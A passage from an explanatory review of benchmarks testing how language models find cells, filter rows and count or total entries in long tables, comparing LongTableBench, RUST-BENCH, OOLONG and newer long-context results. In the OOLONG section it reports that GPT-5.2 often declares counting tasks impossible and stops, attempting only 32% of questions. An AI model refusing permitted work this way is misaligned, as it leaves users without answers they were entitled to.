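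Rows reduced accuracy much less than columns did. Accuracy was 81% at 50 rows and 5 columns, and 43% at 5 rows and 50 columns. It isn't quite clear whether these figures refer to the table's size or the cell's position within a larger table, because the description of the results suggests size while the description of the method suggests position.

Distance from the header can't explain the gap on either reading. If the figures are sizes, both tables have 250 data cells, and the last row is equally far from its header in each. If they are positions in a 50-column table, the cell in row 50 is about ten times as far from its header as the cell in row 5, yet models found it more often. Xing and colleagues think models trained on ordinary prose are bad at reading "vertically". Another explanation is that rows may be easier to count than columns, because each row starts on a new line, while only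 separators divide the cells within a row.

*ViTaB-A* (2026) likewise found that models asked to identify the part of a table that supports an answer got the row right 1.3 to 2 times as often as the column in Markdown tables and images. JSON was the exception, perhaps because it repeats the column names. Xing and colleagues also found that JSON helped models that answer without extended reasoning, especially at finding cells in large tables, so the repetition may be worth the extra tokens for this task. On full questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was also lower for wide tables (27.9%) than for narrow ones (52.8%) in *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025).

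Newer models do far better at finding cells. Xing and colleagues' full benchmark includes the table needle test, and half of its prompts are longer than about 22,700 tokens:

| Model | Extended reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | No | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 44.6% |

A companion task, which gives a value and asks for its position, produced similar scores. Xing and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning across the benchmark that models do well by narrowing a large table to the relevant rows and columns. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 92% is a better guide to current models than GPT-4o's results, though it is probably still too low.

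Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, provide more recent evidence that width needn't stop a model from reading columns. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of labelled examples and asked it to predict the labels of new rows, without tools. In one version, they hid the answers in a column among up to 60 others. The model copied from that column with nearly perfect accuracy at most widths, and its score didn't decline as they added columns. This task is easier than finding a different cell for each question, because the right column stays the same throughout, but the result still counts against the idea that models can't read vertically. When the model had to combine values from different columns to make a prediction, it did get worse as the number of columns grew.

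Misalignment remains a common error on broader table tasks. Xing and colleagues had o4-mini classify about 11,000 of its own wrong answers across 25 kinds of task, and it attributed 28.3% to confusing row or column numbers. That figure is shaky because a separate tally gives only 25.6% for all table-understanding errors, which are supposed to include misalignment, and because a model may not be a good judge of its own mistakes. In one example, a model took the "Season(s)" column of a baseball table with only six columns to be the fifth when it was the sixth.

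### Training on lookups

If models neglect parts of their input, training might teach them to use all of it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this by training Mistral-7B on questions that depended on passages of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. After training, the model missed much less of the information in the middle of its input.

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to tables. GPT-4o produced worked answers for 12,000 practice questions. Half asked for a cell by number, and half were harder lookups, such as moving 17 rows up from a given cell. The team then trained two small models on them, with these results before and after:

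| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell by number | 9.5 → 10.8 | 6.2 → 8.4 |
| Cell by name | 47.6 → 58.4 | 65.7 → 66.5 |
| WikiTableQuestions (Wikipedia tables) | 52.9 → 60.3 | 49.9 → 67.4 |
| TabFact (true or false statements) | 70.0 → 61.3 | 62.8 → 78.6 |
| HiTab (tables with layered headers) | 30.5 → 62.3 | 26.1 → 49.4 |
| TABMWP (maths problems with tables) | 54.4 → 72.4 | 54.8 → 66.2 |

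Scores on the four broader benchmarks rose by an average of 14.6 points, even though Qwen's score on TabFact fell. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that other table skills depend on finding cells.

Llama's results don't fit that explanation very well. Its cell-finding score rose by only one or two points, but its scores on the broader benchmarks rose by 11 to 23. It may instead have learned to work in steps and finish with a clear answer. Scoring used only the last 30 characters of these models' output, so a clearer final answer could raise a score by itself. Training Llama on practice questions from the broader benchmarks, again with worked answers from GPT-4o, gave nearly the same scores on three of the four benchmarks.

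On the fixed-size tables, Qwen improved at every size, from 26.4% to 37.6% at 8×8 and from 2.9% to 10.9% at 32×32. The gain is bigger here than on the main benchmark, which mixes formats, possibly because these tables and the practice tables were all in Markdown.

The results for Llama contradict each other. In the main comparison, training helped at 8×8 and hurt at every larger size. In a follow-up experiment with the same training, the pattern reversed at every size. The untrained model's score at 8×8 also differs between the two experiments, at 16.9% and 26.8%. Whether training helped or hurt Llama's accuracy at finding a cell by number, the effect was small.

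Some of the practice material was also wrong. In one worked answer, GPT-4o looks for row 5, column 26 of a table of Irish towns. It picks the correct row but answers "Core County", the column's header, instead of "Waterford", the cell's content. Another worked answer counts rows from zero, although the test counts from one. Examples like these may partly explain why accuracy in finding cells by number improved so little on the main benchmark.

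## Answering questions over tables of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens

People who paste in a ledger usually want more than one cell. They may ask which shops sold more than 400 items, or whether a claim in an email matches the records. *LongTableBench* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on questions like these, over tables of up to 128,000 tokens. It has 850 questions from 18 fields, including sport, finance and health care, and presents the tables for each question in seven formats (Markdown, CSV, HTML, JSON, XML, LaTeX and SQL), for a total of 5,950 test items.

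The questions come in six types:

- Exact matching asks for a value identified by other columns, such as the ID of the race in round 4 of 1980. (The name has nothing to do with exact-match scoring.)
- Basic conditional filtering asks for every row that meets a condition, such as all sales of at least 987 units.
- Fuzzy conditional manipulation adds looser matching and sorting. One question asks for charter schools in counties whose names start with S.
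- Fact retrieval gives a statement. The model has to copy out the whole row that supports it, or answer "Unsupported".
- External knowledge fusion needs a fact from outside the table, though the published examples supply it in the question ("adults" are users aged 19 to 65).
- Irregular numerical interpretation uses tables in which 70% of the numbers have become Roman numerals, English words or scientific notation.

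All scores are F1.

### Growing a table and checking the answer

The tables come from three public collections that pair databases with questions and queries in SQL, the standard language for searching a database. A program makes a table of a given size by drawing rows from the database until the text is long enough. If a question needs several linked tables, the program draws from them in an order that keeps the links intact, so that, for example, every sale in one table still matches a shop in another.

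Li and colleagues count each table's tokens in all seven formats and label the table by the largest count. XML uses the most tokens, so a "128K" table is that long only in XML or a similarly long format, and is considerably shorter in Markdown or CSV.

Extra rows can change the right answer. Suppose the question is which northern shops sold more than 400:

```
SELECT Store FROM shops WHERE Region = 'North' AND Sales > 400
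```

This query returns Alder on the three-shop table. If the longer table includes a northern shop called Fir with sales of 450, the query returns Alder and Fir. Rerunning the query therefore gives the correct answer for the table's current rows without anyone having to read 100,000 tokens. The team also discarded queries that returned more than ten rows, which limits how much the answer can grow with the table.

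This check covers only the questions taken from the SQL collections. For some of the others, a script computed the answer from a template. For the rest, GPT-4o read the table and wrote both the question and the answer, which is a worrying way to build an answer key for long tables. As a safeguard, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each tried to answer the questions that had no SQL query. The team dropped those that all three models answered well or all three failed, kept the middle half by average score, and reviewed what was left by hand.

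### How far the scores fall

These are F1 scores by length, first over all formats and then in Markdown alone:

| Model | All, 8K | All, 32K | All, 128K | Markdown, 8K | Markdown, 32K | Markdown, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 63.3 | 54.9 | 79.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6 | 58.5 | 47.8 | 76.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 80.1 | 67.2 | 56.4 |
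| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.8 | 54.7 | 45.8 | 74.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.1 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 69.6 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 42.6 | 28.6 | 24.6 |

Every model in the table loses between 14 and 28 points over all formats. In Markdown, however, GPT-4o and Claude score slightly higher at 128K than at 32K, and DeepSeek-V3 loses less than a point. These three models' problems with Markdown had therefore already appeared by 32K.

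Much of GPT-4o's later decline comes from wordier formats. In XML, its score falls from 78.2 to 60.6 to 44.1 as the tables get longer. An XML table in the top tier takes up most of a 128,000-token window, and when an input doesn't fit, Li and colleagues cut out its middle. Some of the low XML scores may come from rows that the model never received. Gemini models accept up to a million tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores almost the same in both formats at 128K, with 50.7 in XML and 51.9 in Markdown.

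The ranking of the top models also depends on how the question types are weighted. At 8K, DeepSeek-R1 trails GPT-4o by four points in the headline scores but leads 79.9 to 77.8 if the six question types count equally. Scores fall as tables get longer under either weighting.

### Filters are harder than lookups

Fuzzy manipulation and basic filtering are the weakest types for GPT-4o, with overall scores of 50.0 and 52.4, against 79.0 for exact matching. Qwen2.5-7B gets 20.6 and 15.2 on the same two. Both types need every qualifying row, so a model that stops looking after the first match loses recall. GPT-4o's scores, averaged over the seven formats, also change with length in quite different ways:

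| Question type | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 93.1 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| Basic filtering | 62.9 | 61.1 | 33.2 |
| Fuzzy manipulation | 74.0 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| Fact retrieval | 81.6 | 63.6 | 73.1 |
| External knowledge | 89.2 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| Irregular numbers | 66.2 | 64.6 | 55.5 |

Written reasoning seems to help with filtering. DeepSeek-R1 scores 66.2 on it, compared with 44.5 for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues also suggest that reasoning helps models handle longer inputs, but their other results don't support that well. Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning, and turning it on lowered the score at every length, including from 32.3 to 26.6 at 128K.

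The benchmark contains little real arithmetic. The instructions for writing open-ended questions ruled out averages and other statistics, so a model could score well and still fail to add up a column.

### Different questions at each length

Three of GPT-4o's six scores rise between 32K and 128K tokens, and fact retrieval rises by more than nine points. DeepSeek-R1's filtering score rises from 82.0 to 88.7 and then falls to 46.9. Longer tables are unlikely to make filtering easier, so the scores probably rose because the questions changed.

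Multiplying 850 questions by seven formats gives exactly 5,950, so each question appears at only one length. Comparing 8K with 128K therefore means comparing different sets of questions about different tables. About 340 questions belong to the shortest tier, 300 to the middle one and 210 to the longest. The longest tier has only about 35 questions of each type, so chance alone can easily move a type's score by eight points. Running the same 35 questions in seven formats doesn't help much, because a hard question is usually hard in all of them.

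Then there is the difficulty filter, which tends to flatten the curve. Suppose a team writes 100 questions at each length and tries them on three models:

| | All three right | Half right on average | All three wrong | Average before filtering | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tables | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 50% |
| Long tables | 20 | 30 | 50 | 35% | 50% |

Dropping the questions that the models all get right or all get wrong turns a 40-point fall into no fall. The real filter is less extreme and doesn't apply to the questions with SQL queries. It would flatten the curve more if the team picked the middle half from all lengths together rather than within each tier. Either way, the filter makes short tables look harder and long ones easier, so it can't have produced the decline.

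The benchmark allows a cleaner comparison between two models at the same length, because both answer the same questions. Qwen2.5-14B has a version trained for inputs of a million tokens. In Markdown, both versions score 54.4 at 8K, but at 128K the ordinary version scores 35.2 and the million-token version 42.3. The questions can't explain this difference, and general ability is an unlikely cause, since the two score the same on short tables. So at least seven points of the ordinary version's 19-point loss seem to come from a problem with long inputs that training can reduce. However, the million-token version of GLM-4-9B scores about the same at 128K as the ordinary one (22.1 against 21.9).

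Asking the same questions at all three lengths and adding only rows that don't qualify would have avoided the problem. *100-LongBench* (2025) brings similar control to long-input tests in general. Its input length is adjustable, and its metric separates what a model already knows from how well it handles a long input.

### Is JSON really that bad?

GPT-4o averages 67.4 in Markdown, 66.2 in CSV, 65.9 in LaTeX, 65.6 in SQL, 64.4 in HTML, 61.0 in XML and 58.7 in JSON. The questions are the same in every format, so this comparison is much fairer than the one between lengths. The 8.7-point gap between Markdown and JSON would be a good reason to convert a JSON file to Markdown before pasting it in.

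But most of the gap comes from one kind of question. In fact retrieval at 8K, these are the scores in the two formats:

| Model | Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.9 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 54.9 |

The scoring is a more likely cause of the JSON results than misreading, because four different models would be unlikely to misread JSON to within about a point of one another. In Li and colleagues' sample of the JSON format, every row has an extra "index" entry that is missing from their other samples. Fact retrieval requires the model to copy out the whole row, so an exact copy from JSON would include an item that the answer key may lack.

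The irregular-number questions reuse some of the fact-retrieval questions. Without either type, GPT-4o's overall gap between Markdown and JSON shrinks from 8.7 points to 3.5. The remaining gap is largest at 128K tokens, where the JSON input is also much longer. These results fit better with Xing and colleagues' finding that JSON can help a model find cells.

Li and colleagues also report that larger models are less sensitive to format. They measure sensitivity as the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst formats, divided by its average score, and get 36% for the small Phi-4-mini and 15% for DeepSeek-V3. But the gap itself is smaller for Phi-4-mini, at 6.3 points compared with 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3. Phi-4-mini's percentage is higher mainly because its average score is only 17. Even by this measure there are exceptions, with Qwen3-8B at 11% and Llama-3.3-70B at 30%.

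Table format doesn't seem to change which recent models perform best. When Ahsan and colleagues asked 700 questions over the same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, Gemini-3-Flash scored highest in all three formats and GPT-5.2 came second.

### Taking the table away

The source databases are public, so a model might remember an answer from its training instead of reading the table. Li and colleagues tested this by asking three models 100 random questions with an empty table:

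| Model | With the table | With an empty table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 11.2 |
| TableGPT2-7B | 42.2 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.7 | 7.2 |

Most of the score can't come from memory. Some of the rest may come from guessing, because a model that sees an empty table can call every claim "Unsupported" and will sometimes be right.

The scores in the control's first column, which Li and colleagues use again when they compare direct reading with row retrieval and text-to-SQL, match the results for the whole 8K tier in Markdown to two decimal places. The two columns may therefore not cover the same 100 questions. The 54.7 is also Llama-3.1-70B's score in the detailed results, where Llama-3.3-70B scores 61.2. Neither problem threatens the conclusion, because the gap is over 30 points. A bigger worry is that the control leaves out GPT-4o and the other leading models, which may have memorised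 more.

### Tables that were already long

Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues (2025), in *RUST-BENCH*, started from real records instead of growing tables to order. They collected 2,031 tables of basketball games and American science grants, with 7,966 questions. The tables average only 45 rows but about 23,000 tokens, because each row includes a passage of prose, such as a match report or a grant abstract. (A shop ledger of that length would have nearly 4,000 rows.)

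Abhyankar and colleagues sorted the tables by size, from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, and measured exact-match accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy fell steadily for all three as the tables grew, most sharply beyond about 35,000 to 50,000 tokens, which is well below the 128,000 or more tokens that the models accept. They attribute the decline to weaknesses in the models' reasoning and attention.

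The longer tables differ in other ways, though:

| | Basketball | Science grants |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per table | 18,300 | 31,900 |
| Average columns | 12 | 28 |
| Questions with no answer in the table | 132 of 5,674 | 372 of 2,292 |

Sorting by length presumably puts the grants tables towards the long end. A fall in accuracy there could be due to their extra columns, the unanswerable questions, or the larger number of questions that draw on several rows. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised unanswerable questions 52% of the time for the basketball tables and 27% for the grants tables.

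However, the three models' overall scores on the two collections differ by only about three points, whether the models answer directly or reason step by step, and are often slightly higher on the grants. If length did as much harm as the size chart suggests, the models should score noticeably worse on the grant tables, which are 75% longer, unless the grant questions are easier in some way that the averages don't show.

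The kinds of mistakes don't show whether table length causes them, either. Abhyankar and colleagues read 100 of Gemini's wrong answers and attributed only 20 to missing or incorrect retrieval. Another 31 had contradictory or incomplete reasoning, 27 were in the wrong form or gave only part of the answer, and 22 involved misread questions, faulty counts or faulty lookups. A longer table could plausibly cause any of these except perhaps the wrong form. In a separate test, the team rewrote table rows as sentences, and accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose even though the rewriting probably made the input longer.

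When a study compares existing tables of different lengths, the tables may also differ in other ways that affect accuracy, so accuracy can appear to rise or fall with length. Adding rows to a single table avoids this problem because its subject and columns can stay the same. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), accuracy on Excel files rose with workbook size, from 65% to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 64% to 89% for GPT-5.5. It was higher still in the largest size category, but that category has only 12 questions, all about one workbook. The small workbooks presumably came with harder questions, as the smallest tables did in the study by Kwok and colleagues.

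### What about newer models?

Li and colleagues and Abhyankar and colleagues tested no models newer than mid-2025. Their GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and their Claude from October 2024. There seem to be no published results for 2026 models on either benchmark, so the score of 54.9 at 128K is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

The closest recent evidence is *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which tests models on 24 financial spreadsheets. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 82.4% of the questions correctly. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 answers 80.4% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 80.2%. On one larger file, with 152 companies in eight funds, GPT-5.2 and Claude both drop to 55% while Gemini stays at 82%. But this is a single file, and it is more complex as well as larger. Most of the files are also short by LongTableBench's standards, since 18 of the 24 fit in GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16,000-token window.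 Still, two of the best models of early 2026 could evidently do much worse on a big spreadsheet, and Gemini's result suggests that this drop was avoidable.

Length itself may no longer be the main obstacle for models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests these and other models on synthetic tasks of varying difficulty, all 128,000 tokens long. Several models do quite well on the easier tasks, but all of them score much lower on the harder ones. Although the tasks don't use tables, the results show that a strong model can handle one problem of 128,000 tokens and fail on another of the same length.

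Some newer table benchmarks no longer put the table in the prompt. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models on datasets of 1,000 rows, which they analyse with Python. The paper's stated reason is that language models are unreliable at finding cells and rows, for which it cites two studies from 2024.

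## Counting and totalling across thousands of entries

A model can answer a lookup question while ignoring nearly all of a table, but a count or a total can depend on every row. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around counting and totalling questions, which they revised in October 2026.

### A table with one column missing

In the synthetic half of Oolong, each entry has a date, a user ID and a short text that belongs to a category. The model doesn't see the category and has to work it out. These entries are made up, but they have the same parts as the real ones:

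| Date | User | Text | Label (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2023 | 1041 | Crashes whenever I open it | negative |
| 9 March 2023 | 2207 | Does exactly what I need | positive |
| 2 April 2023 | 1041 | Still crashing after the update | negative |

The texts in the main test come from eight existing datasets, including app reviews, news headlines and film reviews. Each text is easy to label on its own. To ensure this, the team dropped any entry that two fairly weak models both mislabelled, which removed less than 1% of each dataset.

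The questions come in three types:

- Counting questions ask which label is most common, or how many entries have a given label.
- User questions add a condition, such as which user wrote the most negative reviews.
- Timeline questions ask about change, such as whether negative reviews were more common before a certain date than after it, or in how many months they outnumbered positive ones.

An app review with its date and user ID averages 49 tokens, so a 128K input holds about 2,500 of them. Film reviews are much longer, so only a little over 300 fit. Each length has 400 questions, but they share 16 inputs, so one odd input can affect 25 questions. Oolong uses the same question templates at every length, which makes its results easier to compare across lengths than LongTableBench's.

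Answers that are labels, dates or users have to match exactly. Numbers earn partial credit. If the true count is y and the model answers ŷ, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|

If the true count is 40 and the model answers 37, it is off by 3 and scores 0.75³, or about 0.42. An answer of 39 scores 0.75, and an answer of 30 scores less than 0.06.

The penalty depends on the absolute error, not the percentage error. A model that always counts 5% too low would score 0.56 for answering 38 when the correct count is 40, but 0.003 for answering 380 when it is 400. Longer inputs have larger counts, so a model's score on these questions can fall sharply even if its percentage error stays the same.

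### Scores from 8K to 128K

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

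Gemini-3-Pro is the only model Bertsch and colleagues tested that scores above 50 on inputs of 128K tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 11 points below GPT-5 on the shortest inputs but slightly above it on the longest. Timeline questions are consistently the hardest type.

The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and their records serve as the answer key for questions such as how many spells a character cast. Gemini-3-Pro scores 64.7 on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) and 54.1 on three (175,000 tokens). GPT-5's score falls from 58.7 to 36.5 over the same increase in length.

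Some models do far better on the transcripts than on synthetic inputs of a similar length. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 49.4 on two episodes (about 118,000 tokens), and DeepSeek-R1 scores 47.9 on one. Much of a transcript is chat irrelevant to the question, whereas nearly every synthetic entry matters.

### Supplying the missing column

A model might miscount because it misclassifies a sarcastic review as positive. To find out how much such misclassifications matter, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models an easier version of the task, with the correct label next to each entry. The input is then an ordinary table, and for most questions the model only has to find the relevant rows and count them.

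The labels raised scores by 0.79 to 10.9 points, which is small compared with GPT-5's 39-point drop between 8K and 128K. If accumulated labelling mistakes were causing the decline, the labels should have helped more on longer inputs, but they didn't do so consistently. GPT-5-nano gained no more from the labels than GPT-5 did, so weaker labelling doesn't explain its lower scores either.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is identifying the relevant entries and aggregating them. This is a problem even for ledgers, whose entries are already labelled, because a model totalling them still has to do both. The test doesn't show which of the two steps fails, and the models lost some points by leaving questions unanswered.

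### Running out of room to answer

A model can count carefully by going through the entries one by one and writing down a label for each in its reasoning. This reasoning counts towards the model's output limit.

Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano at low and high reasoning effort. High effort helped on short inputs, made little difference beyond 64K tokens and scored slightly lower than low effort at 256K. They guess that extra effort encourages the model to list every entry while the list still fits. Once it no longer fits, the model has to estimate or take shortcuts, and more effort doesn't lead it to a better method.

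The space needed depends heavily on how much the model writes about each entry. Listing 2,500 reviews would take 12,500 tokens at five tokens per entry, but 250,000 if the model wrote 100 tokens of discussion for each. Larger context windows don't necessarily solve this, because output limits are often much smaller. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's limits as 1 million tokens of context and 128,000 of output. A version of the shop CSV that filled the window would have about 170,000 rows, too many for the model to write even one token about each.

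Gemini-2.5-Pro gave no answer to 64% of the synthetic questions at 256K because it hit its output limit while still reasoning. Gemini-3-Pro did the same on 45%. Google's interface returns nothing when a model hits this limit, so each of these questions scores zero. The inputs filled only a quarter of Gemini-2.5-Pro's context window. Bertsch and colleagues don't know why Gemini-3-Pro hit the limit on only 11.8% of questions at 512K and scored slightly higher there.

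DeepSeek-R1 scores below random guessing at every length. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning traces, 56.3% contain no answer and 75.7% stop mid-sentence. In one published example, the model has 21 pairs of sentences to classify and breaks off at the twentieth, after perhaps two or three thousand tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Bertsch and colleagues say they gave every model its maximum output allowance, but a low cap on output looks like a better explanation for this example than the length of the input.

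GPT-5.2 instead often says the task is impossible and stops. At 256K, GPT-5 attempts 83% of the questions and gets 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempts 32% and gets 52.8% of those right. Across all the questions, GPT-5 answers about 37% correctly and 46% incorrectly, while GPT-5.2 answers about 17% correctly and 15% incorrectly. A user who needs a reliable total might still prefer GPT-5.2 because it gives fewer wrong answers.

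### How far small errors go

Part of the decline needs no explanation beyond the number of entries, as with the earlier example of adding up 2,000 sales figures. If a model handles each row correctly with probability p, independently of the other rows, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that it gets all n rows right is

p^n

If a model has a 99.9% chance of reading each row correctly, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of reading 1,000 rows without a mistake. To total 2,000 shops correctly nine times out of ten, it could misread no more than about one row in 19,000.

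If the chance of an error on each row stays fixed, doubling the number of rows squares the chance of a perfect result. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on 100 rows would succeed 81% of the time on 200, 66% on 400 and 43% on 800.

A real length effect would lower p, the chance of handling each row correctly. If p fell from 0.999 on short tables to 0.998 on a table of 1,000 rows, the chance of a perfect result on the longer table would be 13.5% instead of 37%. An experimenter could double the table's length and check whether the chance of a perfect result falls below the square of its earlier value. Padding the table with irrelevant rows is a weaker test, because the model must also rule out each of those rows. A model counting northern shops, for example, could wrongly include any southern shop.

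The formula assumes that errors are independent, which often doesn't hold. Suppose a model reading a thousand-row table misses one row on average, but always skips ten rows at a time. Then only about one attempt in ten contains an error, so the chance of a perfect result is around 90%.

Errors can also cancel. A model that counts one shop twice and skips another still gets the right count. Errors in a sum are much less likely to cancel, because double-counting a shop with sales of 412 makes up for skipping another only if the skipped shop also sold 412. So p^n is a better description of totals than of counts.

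Oolong adds partial credit on top of this, which makes its scores fall much more slowly than p^n. As a rough check, assume that each error is equally likely to add one to a count or take one away. Choose an error rate that reproduces a model's 8K score, which works out at about half an error per count for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.9 for GPT-5. Then keep the rate per entry the same and double the number of entries at each step. The scores would look like this:

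| Length | Gemini-3-Pro, constant error rate | Gemini-3-Pro, actual | GPT-5, constant error rate | GPT-5, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 91 | 91 | 86 | 86 |
| 16K | 85 | 88 | 78 | 84 |
| 32K | 78 | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| 64K | 69 | 71 | 61 | 61 |
| 128K | 60 | 62 | 51 | 46 |

Gemini-3-Pro does slightly better than a constant error rate predicts. GPT-5 scores about as predicted until 64K, then drops five points below the prediction, perhaps because of a length effect or unanswered questions. The close match is partly luck, because many Oolong questions ask for a label or a date instead of a number, and some concern only a few users. The calculation shows that a fall from 91 to 62 could happen without any length effect, but it doesn't show that either model's error rate is constant.

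This is consistent with the test that supplied the labels. If small errors are accumulating, they are mostly errors in finding and tallying entries, which remain even when the labels are in the text.

### Practising on tables

Xie and colleagues tried to make models better at handling long inputs by training them on table questions with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts each question many times, a judge marks the answers, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what led to the good ones.

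Researchers collected over 10,000 real tables and loaded them into a database. A language model wrote queries, each with a matching question in plain English, and running each query gave the correct answer. Some questions ask for particular values, some ask for column sums and averages, and others need several tables. The researchers kept only the questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The training inputs were up to 16,000 tokens long.

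None of the training data came from Oolong. These are the scores on its synthetic half before and after:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 41.0 | 35.5 |

Training improves DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B even on inputs much longer than those it was trained on. Its score rises from 63.8 to 69.5 on inputs of up to 4K, from 38.5 to 55.5 at 8K–16K, and from 26.3 to 39.0 at 64K–128K. After training, it performs about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, which scores 51.9 in the same comparison, but far worse than Gemini-3-Pro, which scores 78.4.

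In training, the number of cells a question involves seems to matter more than the length of the table. When Xie and colleagues trained the 32B model only on questions that involve up to 30 cells, its Oolong score rose slightly, from 39.4 to 40.3. Raising the limit to 100 cells brought the score to 44.1, and including questions with more than 300 cells brought it to 51.4. Training only on tables of at most 4,000 tokens, however, still raised it to 47.7. The model apparently learns to aggregate by practicing on questions that require it, even when the tables are fairly short. The 14B model's results are less consistent. Its score dropped to 34.5 with the 100-cell limit, then recovered to 46.0 with the full set.

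The models may also have learned to finish within a token limit. Xie and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens during training, so a model that ran past the cap would earn no reward. On Oolong, some models lose many points because they don't finish reasoning. The three models that improved can all reason at length before they answer, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase, got worse. Comparing the number of unfinished answers before and after training would help show how much of the gain comes from better counting.

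### Where the strongest models stand

Gemini-3-Pro's 62.4 is still the best score at 128K in Bertsch and colleagues' results. They didn't test any of the frontier models released in the second half of 2026, which are surely better, and the best evidence on those models comes from other tests.

One of them is MRCR, which OpenAI uses to measure long-input ability. The model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests, such as poems on the same topic, and has to reproduce a particular one, say the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives results for the hardest version, with eight similar items:

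| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges. That seems about right for this kind of retrieval, since a model that can tell eight near-identical items apart in almost a million tokens shouldn't have much trouble finding Alder's sales for March.

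MRCR requires counting only to eight, and a good score on it doesn't guarantee a good score on totalling tasks. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but scored half as high as GPT-5 on Oolong at 128K tokens, because it refused many questions.

GraphWalks is closer to a table task. Its input is a long list of links between the points of a network, which amounts to a table with two columns, "from" and "to". In the "parents" version, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one. That is the same as filtering the table on its second column. The harder version, BFS (breadth-first search), requires following links outwards from a starting point for several steps, so each step depends on the one before. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, quotes these F1 scores from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with its Mythos 5 model in June 2026:

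| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256K tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| BFS, 1M tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Parents, 1M tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |

The 97.5 is impressive, since it means Mythos 5 evidently can find nearly every matching row in a million tokens. GPT-4o scored an F1 of only 33.2 on LongTableBench's filtering questions at 128K, though those tables were messier and the conditions more complicated. Mythos 5 scored 18 points lower on BFS than on parents at the same length, which again suggests that the amount of work a question demands affects the score. Its BFS score also fell 12 points between 256K and 1M, so bigger inputs still cause trouble even for this model.

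OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes as the company's newest frontier model, so even these figures probably understate what the best models can do. However, neither MRCR nor GraphWalks tests totals over every entry. An F1 of 97.5 can mean that a few rows are missing from an otherwise good list, but leaving those rows out of a sum would make it wrong. People who need exact totals have little reason to make a model count unaided, since a program can label each entry with a separate call to the model and then add up the results. Researchers have already run recursive and agent systems on Oolong.

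## Inventing answers about things the input does not contain

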